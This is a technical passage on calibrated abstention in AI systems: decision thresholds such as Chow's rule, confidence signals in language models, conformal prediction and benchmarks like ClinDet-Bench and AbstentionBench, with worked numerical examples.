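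They tested this with puzzles in which a model had to work out a hidden rule for changing one string of letters into another. They made some letters lowercase at random and accepted either case as correct, so a puzzle could have several right answers. As they added more of this noise, the model's ordinary uncertainty rose but the measure of imprecision stayed flat. This is useful because the second check covers questions with several right answers, and the third covers missing evidence. As the model saw more worked examples, it made fewer errors, but its uncertainty stayed high when measured by ordinary confidence scores. The measure of imprecision followed the errors more closely.

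These results show that the ranges carry information, but they don't show that the endpoints are right. *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) tested endpoints by asking small, inexpensive models for intervals around rough estimates of quantities. The intervals contained the true answer less often than they should have. Coverage hardly changed when the requested confidence rose from 90 to 99.8 percent, though a 99.8 percent interval should miss only a fiftieth as often. Asking such a model for a very safe range therefore produces one that is not much more likely to contain the answer.

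### When the missing fact cannot matter

A range can be enough to settle a decision. Suppose a delivery firm should lease vans only if a congestion charge is more than 50 percent likely to survive, and a shop should buy a parcel locker if that chance is above 10 percent. If the evidence supports only "between 20 and 45 percent", the firm should refuse the lease and the shop should buy the locker.

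Doctors face this situation when a test result is missing. CHADS₂ is a score for the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, being 75 or older, and diabetes, and two points for a previous stroke or brief blockage of blood flow to the brain. A total of 2 or more means high risk.

Suppose a 78-year-old patient has high blood pressure, no heart failure and no earlier stroke, and nobody knows whether she has diabetes. The known items total 2, so her score is 2 or 3. If treatment starts at 2, she meets the threshold either way. A system should withhold a single score but still say that she meets the threshold. An average such as 2.3 would be worse than answering 2 or 3, because no patient can score 2.3.

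If the same patient had normal blood pressure, her score would be 1 or 2, and the decision would depend on the missing fact. In general, missing facts can't change the decision if the lowest possible score reaches the threshold or the highest possible score is below it.

*ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can apply this rule. It used 94 cases based on 16 medical scores, and some of the cases had items missing. A model had to say whether the patient met the threshold, did not meet it, or could not be judged. Each of the eight models was tested only on scores it had already explained correctly. The models were nearly always right when the information was complete. The table gives the share of correct answers for five of them when items were missing.

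| Model | Decision settled, plain prompt | Decision settled, cautious prompt | Decision open, plain prompt | Decision open, cautious prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 85% | 11% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93% | 93% | 57% | 77% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 100% | 43% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 72% | 62% | 69% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81% | 62% | 64% | 86% |

The cautious prompt included instructions to think step by step and to choose "unable to determine" if unsure, along with a warning that the user would go to prison for the model's mistakes. With this prompt, Llama 4 Maverick got better at recognising open cases and worse at recognising settled ones, as if it had just become more likely to abstain overall. Across all models and prompts, better performance on settled cases tended to go with worse performance on open ones. Watanabe and colleagues conclude that reducing premature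 judgments inevitably increases unnecessary abstention. But in their own results, Gemini 3 Pro made fewer premature judgments and still got every settled case right, which counts against "inevitably".

When the models reasoned step by step, 102 of their 125 mistakes came from filling in a missing item with a plausible value, usually by treating a condition that the case did not mention as absent. Some of these mistakes may reflect how people read medical notes, since doctors often leave out conditions that a patient does not have. The researchers did not test any doctors, reasoning that the right answers follow from the rules. Whatever the cause, a system should try every possible value of the missing item, including unlikely ones, and see whether the decision changes. All eight models are now at least a generation old, so newer ones may do better.

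### Three days of traffic counts

In case C, the missing evidence affects the answer. The three counts showed falls of 4, 12 and 18 percent. Their average is 11.3 percent, which would give a rating of 6 at one point for every two percent.

To see how far that average might be from the figure for the whole year, the system can start with how much the days differ. Their standard deviation is 7.0 percentage points. Dividing by the square root of 3 gives a standard error of about 4.1, the typical error of an average based on three such days. With so few days, a 95 percent interval has to extend 4.3 standard errors either way:

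11.3 ± 4.3 × 4.1, or roughly −6 to 29 percent

This interval covers every rating from 0 to 10 and includes the possibility that traffic rose. An 80 percent interval runs from about 4 to 19 percent, which corresponds to ratings from 2 to 9. The standard error is 36 percent of the estimate. Statistics Canada's limit in the table described earlier was 35 percent, so the agency would have printed an F instead of the figure.

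More counts would narrow the interval. If the average and the spread stayed the same, the results would be as follows.

| Days counted | 95 percent interval for the fall in traffic | Ratings it allows |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −6% to 29% | 0 to 10 |
| 30 | 9% to 14% | 4 to 7 |
| 100 | 10% to 13% | 5 or 6 |

All these intervals assume that the counted days are typical of the year. If all three days fell in the school holidays, the true figure could easily lie outside the intervals.

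A system could also use what it knows about other cities. Suppose charges in large cities cut traffic by 15 percent on average, give or take 4 points. This average is about as informative as the three counts, so the system should weight the two roughly equally, which gives an estimate of 13 percent and a rating of 7. But suppose charges in small towns cut traffic by only 5 percent, again give or take 4 points. Using small towns instead would give an estimate of 8 percent and a rating of 4. If the city is medium-sized and nothing shows which group it belongs with, the system has two precise answers and no evidence favouring either, as with the workshop coin.

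The system can still answer some simpler questions. Going by the counts alone, and assuming the days are typical, there is about a 95 percent chance that traffic fell at all and about a 61 percent chance that it fell by at least 10 percent. A council that had promised to keep the charge if it reduced traffic would learn much of what it needed from the first figure, and less from a rating of 6, which would also seem more exact.

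### Climate reports and the rising sea

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, has rules for deciding how precise a statement the evidence allows. Under its 2010 guidance, authors express confidence in words, from "very low" to "very high", and likelihood as a probability. Each likelihood term covers a range, with "likely" meaning 66 to 100 percent and "very likely" meaning 90 to 100 percent.

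| What the authors can establish | What they should state |
|---|---|
| The quantity is ambiguous, or scientists understand the processes behind it poorly | How much evidence there is and how far it agrees, with no confidence level or likelihood |
| Only whether it will rise or fall | The direction, with a confidence level if possible |
| Only its order of magnitude | The order of magnitude, with a confidence level if possible |
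| A range | The range, with a likelihood if possible and otherwise a confidence level |
| A probability or a full distribution | The probabilities |

These rules let authors report what they know without inventing the rest. Under the same rules, the system in case C could say that traffic very probably fell but that the size of the fall is uncertain.

In its 2007 report, the IPCC used models to project that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres between the end of the twentieth century and the 2090s, depending partly on future emissions. These figures left out any future rapid changes in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica, because scientists did not understand them well enough to model. The IPCC therefore gave no best estimate or upper bound, and said that larger rises were possible.

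Many readers took the range to be complete. The IPCC's previous report, in 2001, had given a range that reached 88 centimetres, and the climate scientist Stefan Rahmstorf complained in 2007 that news articles were describing a drop from 88 to 59 as good news. The two figures were not comparable, and the IPCC never meant 59 centimetres as an upper limit.

The IPCC was right not to give an upper bound it could not support. But the top of its published range looked like one, and the warning about ice was easy to lose when people copied the figures. Leaving out the range would have hidden what the models did show about warming water and melting glaciers. It would have been better to label the range, wherever it appeared, as the rise *excluding* rapid changes in ice flow. Under the 2010 guidance, a step in this direction, authors should state the assumptions behind a range and, where appropriate,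 how likely values outside it are.

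## Setting the threshold for abstaining

The fourth check is whether the system is accurate enough. Case D passes the first three checks, but the system's past ratings of this kind were wrong by three points or more about half the time. Whether the system should still answer depends on how much harm a wrong rating would do and what the person would do without a rating.

### Chow's rule

*Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) traces the formal study of abstention to C. K. Chow, who derived the best rule for it in 1957. Suppose a correct answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1 and abstaining costs *c*. If the system's most likely answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected loss from answering is 1 − *p*. It should therefore answer only if 1 − *p* is less than *c*, which means

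*p* > 1 − *c*

If *c*, the ratio of the penalty for abstaining to the penalty for an error, is 0.1, the system should answer only when it is more than 90 percent sure. On a yes-or-no question, abstaining is worth considering only if *c* is below 1/2, because the more likely answer has at least a 50 percent chance of being right. On a scale with eleven ratings, the most likely rating could have a probability of only 1/11, so abstaining can make sense for any *c* below 10/11.

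The atmospheric scientist Elizabeth Barnes uses a similar rule in exams. Her students can write "IDK" on any question and hand in a solution within 24 hours for half credit, as she explains in *IDK*. A student who is certain to solve the problem at home should answer in the exam only if she is more than 50 percent sure of her answer. If she has an 80 percent chance of solving it at home, "IDK" earns her an average of 40 percent of the marks, so her threshold falls to 40 percent.

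A higher penalty for abstaining leads to fewer abstentions and more errors. Chow (1970) showed in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* that the error rate can be calculated from how the abstention rate changes with the threshold. Suppose raising the threshold from 80 to 81 percent makes a system abstain on another 2 percent of questions. Those answers had about a 19.5 percent chance of being wrong, so the share of questions it gets wrong falls by about 0.4 percentage points. This calculation doesn't require marking the answers, but the system's probabilities have to be right.

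### The value of a true belief

Philosophers arrived at the same rule by asking when a person should believe something. Easwaran (2015), in *Dr. Truthlove*, gives a true belief a value of *R*, charges *W* for a false one and counts having no belief as 0. The expected value of believing a claim with probability *p* is *pR* − (1 − *p*)*W*, which is positive only if

*p* > *W* / (*R* + *W*)

In *Lockeans Maximize Expected Accuracy*, Dorst gives an example in which a true belief scores 1 and a false one scores −2, so the threshold is 2/3. Both philosophers assume that a false belief loses at least as many points as a true one gains. Otherwise a person could always get a positive total score by believing both that a charge cut traffic and that it didn't.

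This is Chow's calculation in different units. If we measure each outcome by how far it falls short of a true belief, a true belief loses 0, suspending judgment loses *R* and a false belief loses *R* + *W*. Dividing by *R* + *W* turns these losses into 0, *R*/(*R* + *W*) and 1. Chow's *c* is therefore *R*/(*R* + *W*), and 1 − *c* is *W*/(*R* + *W*). Dorst's example is the same as Chow's rule with a loss of one third for abstaining.

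An engineer using Chow's rule can include costs such as money, delay and injury, whereas Easwaran counts only truth and falsity. He follows William James in treating the balance between them as a matter of temperament, since some people care more about finding truths and others about avoiding errors.

Dorst thinks the balance also depends on the question. Suppose Steve holds 480 of the 1,000 tickets in a lottery and 520 other people hold one each. Most of us would say "Steve" if asked who we think will win, though he will probably lose. We would say "lose" if asked whether he will win or lose. On Dorst's account, the first question makes a wrong guess about the winner less serious. A user who asks an AI system for its best guess also makes a wrong answer less serious. If *W* falls from 2 to 0.5 while *R* stays at 1, the threshold drops from 67 to 33 percent.

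Isaac Levi, who treated accepting an answer as a gamble as early as 1967, proposed a rule that compares each answer's probability with how informative it would be to rule that answer out, instead of using a simple threshold. In a fair lottery with 100 tickets, someone with a threshold of 2/3 believes of every ticket that it will lose. Levi's rule doesn't allow her to rule out any ticket, because none is less likely to win than the others. Dorst attributes the difference to Levi's requirement that people believe everything that follows from their beliefs. Someone who believed of every ticket that it would lose would then have to believe that no ticket would win.

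Easwaran accepts that sensible beliefs can conflict in this way, as when an author believes every claim in her book but also believes that the book contains a mistake. An AI system that follows the threshold rule is in the same position. If it gives 100 independent answers, each 99 percent likely to be right, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one is wrong. A council that adds up all 100 figures needs a higher threshold for each than someone who uses only one.

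### Probabilities and estimates

Chow's rule assumes that every answer is simply right or wrong, but a probability can be better or worse. Under the Brier score, a system that honestly reports a probability *p* expects to lose *p*(1 − *p*). If abstaining costs 0.16, it should abstain when

*p*(1 − *p*) > 0.16

which is true when *p* is between 0.2 and 0.8. The system would report 90 percent, with an expected loss of 0.09, but withhold 60 percent, with an expected loss of 0.24. If abstaining cost 0.25 or more, it would never abstain.

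Under this rule, the system would withhold a forecast of 50 percent for a fair coin, although nobody could give a better one. Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, avoid this by comparing the system with an ideal forecaster who knows the true probabilities. Their system abstains when the expected difference in loss, which they call *regret*, exceeds a set threshold. Foster and Hart's regret is a different measure, which compares decision rules.

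Under the Brier score, saying 50 percent when the true chance is *t* gives a regret of (*t* − 0.5)². The regret is zero for the fair coin. For a coin from the workshop that makes biased coins, it averages 1/12, or about 0.083, if every bias is equally likely. A system that limits average regret to 0.05 would answer "50 percent" for the fair coin and withhold a probability for the workshop coin.

This is a better rule for probabilities because it withholds a number only when a better-informed forecaster would have a better one. But applying it requires knowing how likely each bias is. If the workshop made only two-headed and two-tailed coins, the regret would be 0.25. The evidence favours neither assumption, so a request that fails the third check may not have a definite regret to compare with the limit.

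For estimates of quantities, *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar rule for squared error. The best estimate is the probability-weighted average of the possible values. Its expected squared error is the variance, so the system should abstain when the variance exceeds the penalty for abstaining. For example, if giving no estimate of a fall in traffic is as bad as being wrong by 5 percentage points, the penalty is 5², or 25, and the system should answer only if its standard deviation is below 5 points.

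The variance is usually unknown, so Cheng and colleagues train a second component to reject estimates whose squared error is larger than the penalty for abstaining. Early in training, the estimates can be so bad that this component learns to reject all of them.

### A rating for case D

Suppose the system's past errors on congestion charges were as follows.

| Error in points | Share of past ratings | Contribution to average squared error |
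|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0 |
| 1 | 20% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.8 |
| 3 | 30% | 2.7 |
| 4 | 20% | 3.2 |
| All | 100% | 6.9 |

If a system's rating is wrong by at least three points half the time, its average squared error is at least 4.5, however small its other errors are. If having no rating is as bad as having one that is two points off, abstaining is equivalent to a squared error of 4, so the system should withhold its rating.

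The direction of the errors matters. If all the ratings were too high, they were too high by 2.3 points on average. Subtracting 2.3 from each new rating would reduce the expected squared error from 6.9 to 1.6, and the system could answer. A developer should look for a consistent bias before deciding that a system is too inaccurate to use.

The cost of abstaining depends on what the person will do instead. Suppose a rating that is wrong by three points or more costs the council £2,000. An engineer charges £300 and makes such a mistake 5 percent of the time, so relying on her has an expected cost of £400, compared with £1,000 for relying on the system. In Chow's terms, *c* is 400/2,000, or 0.2, and the system should answer only if it is more than 80 percent sure of being within two points.

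But suppose the council can't afford an engineer, and its own guess would be wrong by three points or more 60 percent of the time. Withholding the rating would then cost £1,200, and the council would do better with the system's unreliable rating. A developer who sets a high threshold because errors are expensive may forget that the user still has to decide when the system abstains.

If an engineer does take over, it may be better not to show her the system's rating. Ruggieri and Pugnana describe a 2022 study by Bondi and colleagues in which people did better when they were told that an AI system had deferred to them but were not shown its prediction.

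### Answering only some questions

The system in case D may do much better on some charges than on others. In *selective classification*, a system answers some inputs and abstains on the rest. It gives each prediction a confidence score and answers only if the score is above a threshold. *Coverage* is the share of inputs it answers, and *selective risk* is its error rate on those inputs.

Here are ten predictions, sorted from most to least confident. Each row shows the coverage and selective risk if the system answers that question and every question above it.

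| Confidence | Result | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | Right | 10% | 0% |
| 0.95 | Right | 20% | 0% |
| 0.91 | Right | 30% | 0% |
| 0.88 | Wrong | 40% | 25% |
| 0.84 | Right | 50% | 20% |
| 0.77 | Right | 60% | 17% |
| 0.70 | Wrong | 70% | 29% |
| 0.64 | Right | 80% | 25% |
| 0.58 | Wrong | 90% | 33% |
| 0.52 | Wrong | 100% | 40% |

The *risk-coverage curve* plots the last column against the one before it. A perfect confidence score would rank all six right answers at the top, so the risk would stay at zero up to 60 percent coverage.

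A developer can choose a point on the curve without deciding how bad an abstention is compared with an error. If she will accept a risk of at most 20 percent, the highest possible coverage is 60 percent. If the system has to answer at least 80 percent of questions, the lowest possible risk is 25 percent. A coverage target suits an office where one engineer handles every question the system declines and has time for only two in ten. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) derives the best strategy for each kind of target.

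Chow's rule needs calibrated confidence scores, but a developer with a target and some marked examples can use any scores that rank right answers above wrong ones. For example, halving every score in the table would leave the curve unchanged, because the curve depends only on the order of the scores, but a system using Chow's rule with a threshold of 0.8 would then answer nothing.

Ten examples are too few to set a threshold. The first three answers are all correct, but a system that is right only two thirds of the time would get three in a row right nearly a third of the time. To be 95 percent confident that the error rate above a threshold is below 5 percent, a developer would need to see 59 answers above it without an error, and more if she tried several thresholds and kept the best.

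### Where the confidence score comes from

A language model can supply a confidence score in several ways. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025) compare most of the common ones in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*.

*Token probability* is the probability the model gave to each word or part of a word as it wrote the answer. Multiplying these probabilities penalises long answers. For example, four tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.66. The geometric mean adjusts for length and gives 0.9. Token probabilities take almost no extra computation, but many companies don't let users of their models see them.

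*Agreement* is the share of repeated answers to the same question that match the first. It works with any model but requires several answers. For numbers, someone also has to decide what counts as a match, since 12 percent and 12.1 percent differ as text but are nearly the same estimate.

A model can also check its own answer after writing it, or another model can check it. Bouchard and Chauhan found that token probabilities and agreement consistently detected errors better than such judges. But the best method varied from one set of questions to another, and a weighted average of the scores, tuned on marked examples, usually did better than any single score. Still, in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), asking Phi-2 and several Qwen models to check their own answers worked substantially better than using average token probability on one set of multiple-choice questions,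 ARC-Challenge.

The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) reports a test of this method on five Qwen2.5 models, using questions about facts and mathematics. The models were asked to give their confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels, and as a choice between answering and passing. In the last version, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 2 and a pass scored 0.

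With the values in Dorst's example, a model should answer whenever it is more than two thirds sure. The models stated a confidence of 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 replies, but passed on 27 percent of those same questions. Their stated confidence was almost unrelated to whether they chose to answer, with a rank correlation of −0.07. A developer who set a threshold of 0.8 on stated confidence would therefore get very few abstentions, and not on the questions the model itself chose to pass on.

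Ghosh and colleagues also compared stated confidence with agreement across ten samples and with a probe of the model's internal state. They used the five labels for stated confidence and converted all the signals to probabilities. On the 842 questions for which they had every signal, the models were right 28 percent of the time.

| Signal | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
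| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Internal probe | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement across samples | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Higher is better for resolution, and lower is better for the other two. Stated confidence is the best calibrated signal but the least useful, because it stayed close to the models' average accuracy, like a forecast that gives the usual chance of rain every day. The 842 questions came from ten combinations of model and question type, and in nine of them stated confidence never rose above 50 percent after conversion. With a threshold of two thirds, the system would have abstained on every question in those nine.

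The probe's results need some caution because Ghosh and colleagues trained it to predict whether a model's samples would disagree, not whether its answers would be wrong. Also, on factual questions, a classifier given only the question's words usually predicted disagreement about as well as the probe did in the early layers where the probe first became informative. The probe may therefore have learned which topics are obscure rather than anything about the model's knowledge.

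Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) found the opposite ranking in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*. They tested two models on 100 trivia questions. Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.94, while agreement with three further samples reached 0.77 and 0.79.

The two studies may not conflict. The models Meyer and colleagues tested made only nine and eight errors, so different results on a few questions could change the AUROC considerably. Three extra samples also give a much coarser score than ten. The models in Meyer's study were right more than 90 percent of the time, while the Qwen models were mostly wrong, so stated confidence may become more informative as models improve.

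A model that has learned a false fact will repeat it, so its samples can agree on a wrong answer no matter how many are drawn. In Meyer and colleagues' study, all the samples supported the wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. Stated confidence can change with the wording of the question. Asking about the same answers in different but equivalent words moved 4 to 9 percent of them across a threshold of 0.8.

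Every signal is less reliable on harder questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 mini on 50 graduate-level science questions and 50 competition mathematics problems. On the science questions, agreement correlated most strongly with being right, but stated confidence gave the better risk-coverage curve, and the sample was too small to show which signal was better. The model got nearly all the mathematics problems wrong. It gave a usable confidence figure on only three, and those averaged 92 percent. The paper concludes that none of the signals is reliable enough to use alone in deciding when to abstain.

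All this evidence comes from small or older models, or from small samples, so it can't show which signal is best for the leading models of late 2026. It does give developers reason to test several signals on their own questions. No signal can replace the first check, because a model's confidence can be just as high for a charge that never existed.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* uses a system's past errors to provide a guarantee about its next answer, and it does not require the system's confidence scores to be accurate. Ruggieri and Pugnana describe it as a way to produce a set of answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability.

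Suppose a developer knows the size of the system's rating errors on 19 earlier charges and wants a range with a 90 percent guarantee of containing the correct rating. She sorts the errors by size and takes the 18th smallest, which is 4 points for the record in case D. When the system rates a new charge 7, she reports a range of 3 to 10, because the scale ends at 10.

If the new charge is the same kind as the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when the errors are ranked by size. It therefore has at least an 18 in 20 chance of being no larger than the 18th smallest of the earlier errors. This guarantee holds for bad systems as well as good ones, but a bad system gets wider ranges. In case D the range covers most of the scale, a clear sign that the rating isn't worth giving.

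The guarantee applies to all questions together, so the error rate can be higher among the questions a system chooses to answer. Suppose a system with a fixed list of possible answers produces a set of them for each of 100 questions, and 90 of the sets contain the correct answer. Fifty sets contain a single answer, and eight of those answers are wrong. The other fifty contain several answers, and only two omit the correct one. If the system answers only when the set has one answer, its error rate is 16 percent, even though 90 percent of all the sets contain the correct answer. A developer who wants to limit errors among the answers people see has to measure the selective risk directly.

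### Unfamiliar questions

A threshold and a conformal guarantee are reliable only if new questions resemble the ones used to set them. If all 19 earlier charges were in very large cities, the 90 percent guarantee does not cover a charge in a small town.

Confidence scores also tend to be less accurate on unfamiliar questions. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) measured the average gap between accuracy and a confidence score that combined stated confidence with agreement. The gap was 17.6 percentage points on questions like those in the training data and 30.5 on other kinds. Extra training reduced the gaps to 9.7 and 18.2 points, which left calibration on unfamiliar questions slightly worse than it had been on familiar ones before the training.

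A wrong threshold can cause large losses when confidence scores are too high. Suppose a system gives each of its answers about small towns a confidence of 85 percent, but only 55 percent of them are right. If a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1 and an abstention as a loss of 0.2, Chow's rule is to answer whenever confidence is above 80 percent. The system therefore answers every question, at an average loss of 0.45, compared with 0.2 if it always abstained.

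One remedy is to add outlier abstention, which makes the system decline inputs that are rare in its training data, whatever the confidence score. The system would then decline to judge a town much smaller than any in the data, but it might still give a number for a city of ordinary size where drivers had found a way to avoid the charge, unless the data recorded that avoidance.

### Unequal effects

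A confidence threshold can lower the overall error rate while making the system less accurate for some people. Ruggieri and Pugnana cite a 2021 study by Jones and colleagues that found selective classification can increase differences in accuracy between social groups.

| | Large cities | Small towns | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Error rate without a threshold | 10% | 20% | 12% |
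| Questions answered with the threshold | 700 | 100 | 800 |
| Errors among those | 28 | 25 | 53 |
| Error rate with the threshold | 4% | 25% | 6.6% |

The overall error rate has fallen by nearly half, but the rate for small towns has risen. This can happen if the system is most confident about the towns it wrongly treats as scaled-down cities. Only 15 of the 100 small-town answers it withheld were wrong, so the threshold removed the more accurate half of its small-town answers. The system also declines half of the questions from small towns but only an eighth of those from large cities. As Ruggieri and Pugnana point out, people whose cases a system declines may have to wait for a decision or never get one.

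The developer could set a separate threshold for small towns, but raising it would not help if the system's confidence is highest where it makes the most mistakes. She would first need a better confidence score for those towns and enough marked examples from them to test it. Until then, the system should withhold all its small-town ratings if a 20 percent error rate is too high. Otherwise, it should give all of them, since that produces a lower error rate than using the threshold.

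## Training and grading models to abstain

A developer can block doubtful answers with a threshold or try to build a model that declines to give them. Many models answer even when told not to guess. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a DeepSeek model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew. The model gave three different dates, all wrong.

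### Why guessing pays

Some errors come from the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. A model can't work out an obscure person's birthday from other facts in the text. Kalai and colleagues prove a result implying that if 20 percent of the birthdays in the text appear only once, a model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong after this stage, even if the text contains no mistakes. The proof compares writing true statements with the easier task of telling true statements from false ones. Roughly, a model's error rate on the first task is at least twice its error rate on the second. If the model has never seen a person's birthday, it can only guess whether a given date is right, so it misjudges half the time, and nearly every date it writes will be wrong.

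A model could avoid these errors by saying "I don't know", and later training is supposed to teach it when to do so. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage abstaining, because most give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either an error or "I don't know". A model with probability *p* of being right then expects *p* points from answering and none from abstaining, so it maximizes its expected score by always guessing, even when its chance of being right is 1 in 365.

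Suppose two models can each reliably answer 600 of 1,000 questions. One abstains on the other 400 and scores 600. The other guesses, gets 40 of them right and scores 640, so it ranks higher despite giving 360 false answers.

Kalai and colleagues checked how ten influential benchmarks score "I don't know". Nine gave it no credit, including SWE-bench (programming) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions). In the tenth, WildBench, a language model scores replies to real users from 1 to 10. The guidelines give 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors and 3 or 4 to one that does not help the user, so "I don't know" could score lower than a false answer.

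### Stating the threshold in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question. A correct answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and an error would lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points. By the same reasoning as Chow's rule, a model then maximizes its expected score by answering only when its probability of being right is above *t*.

If *t* is 0.75, an error costs 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper prints 2, which would fit a threshold of two thirds.) The expected scores from answering are

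at 60 percent confidence: 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6

at 80 percent confidence: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2

The model should therefore abstain in the first case and answer in the second. Under the usual marking it would answer in both.

They want this rule added to the benchmarks that developers already use, because one more hallucination test would have little effect while many others reward guessing. They also want the threshold stated openly, because a single model could then be the best at every threshold. If the penalty were hidden, developers would have to guess how cautious a model should be.

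One objection is that a model may not act on a threshold just because the prompt contains one. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* gave Qwen3-14B trivia questions with thresholds of 65 and 85 percent. The model answered 79 percent of them and got 43 percent of those answers wrong. Kalai and colleagues could reply that new marking rules are meant to change how developers train models, but their paper offers a theory and an audit, and no experiment showing that the change would work.

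The scheme also has no category for an answer that corrects a false premise in the question. For example, a test might ask how much a nonexistent congestion charge cut traffic, and its answer key might list "12 percent". A model that says there was no charge would lose 3 points, while one that says "I don't know" would lose none. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the categories of correct, incorrect and "I don't know" are incomplete.

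A version of their paper appeared in *Nature* in April 2026, and researchers who study abstention have taken up the idea. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* uses the same score, rescaled so that a correct answer earns 1 − *t* and an error loses *t*. General benchmarks seem to have changed less. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) still describes accuracy and success rate as common measures of progress, and complains that they reveal little about what a model does when it does not succeed.

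### What AbstentionBench found

In June 2025 Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on AbstentionBench, which combines 20 sets of questions and covers six reasons to abstain. These reasons correspond roughly to the four checks.

| Reason to abstain | What is wrong | Check that fails |
|---|---|---|
| False premise | The question rests on a false statement | Presupposition |
| Subjective | The answer depends on personal viewpoint | Scale |
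| Underspecified intent | It is unclear what the person wants | Scale |
| Underspecified context | A necessary fact is missing | Evidence |
| Answer unknown | Nobody has an agreed answer | Evidence |
| Stale | The answer may have changed since training | Reliability |

The main measure was recall, or how often a model abstained when it should have. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknowable answers to nearly zero on a set of medical questions. Model size made almost no difference. Llama 3.1 did about as well with 8 billion parameters as with 405 billion.

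Training models to reason at length made them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they came from and found that abstention fell by an average of 24 percent, though this figure rests on only those two pairs. The drop also appeared in mathematics and science, the subjects that this kind of training emphasises. The models often expressed doubt while reasoning and then gave a definite answer anyway. In another series of models, abstention got worse after a stage of training that rewarded verifiably correct answers, which fits Kalai and colleagues' explanation.

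A language model judged whether each reply was an abstention, and it agreed with human labels 88 percent of the time. If it misjudged abstentions and other replies at the same rate, two models whose true abstention rates differed by 20 points would appear to differ by only about 15. The test can therefore still detect large differences between models, though it may miss small ones.

The models, which include GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are now old, and the newer results come from small models. Arora and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 averages an F1 score of 0.59 on AbstentionBench. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of a model's abstentions that were warranted. A system that always abstained would score 0.67 on a test where half the questions call for abstention, so 0.59 is unimpressive.

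*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on three question sets that AbstentionBench also uses. On average, the models leaned towards answering 27 percent of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11 percent for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41 percent for Gemma 3 4B. Larger models were generally better than smaller ones from the same family at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones, so the finding that size hardly matters may not hold for newer models.

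### Doubts that do not reach the answer

Reasoning models may fail to abstain even when they contain the information they need to do so. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave five of them mathematics problems that other researchers had made unsolvable, for example by deleting a necessary fact. They prompted the models to say "I don't know" if a problem lacked information. In a problem about the price of an appliance, one model made up a handling charge of $9.99 and answered 6. In other failures, models kept trying to solve the problem until they ran out of space, without reaching an answer.

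When Liu and colleagues interrupted these endless attempts and asked for an answer, the models could correctly abstain in more than half of the cases. A probe of the models' internal state also distinguished solvable from unsolvable problems, with an accuracy above 80 percent for most models by the end of the reasoning. "Err knowingly" is a strong description of these results, because a probe can show that the information is present but not that the model uses it. The probe may also have partly detected odd wording left by the edits.

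Liu and colleagues used the probe to decide when to interrupt a model with a reminder not to assume anything the problem didn't state.

| Model | Abstained on unsolvable problems, before | After | Right on solvable problems, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 17% | 61% | 62% | 61% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37% | 74% | 70% | 68% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54% | 78% | 67% | 65% |

The reminder was important because when the Llama model was stopped early without it, the model invented answers to 33 percent of the unsolvable problems, up from 28 percent.

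Nguyen and colleagues looked for the parts of a network that make it more likely to answer. Just before a model writes its first word, it gives every possible word a score. The researchers took the highest score of any word that doesn't begin an abstention and subtracted the highest score of any word that does, such as "Unsure". The sign of this difference matched whether the model answered or abstained 97.6 percent of the time.

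Each score is a sum of contributions from many components, arranged in layers. Nguyen and colleagues turned components up and down and found that a small share of them, typically about 5 percent, had most of the influence on the choice. Those that favour answering tend to act in earlier layers than those that favour abstaining, which are often too weak to reverse answering's lead.

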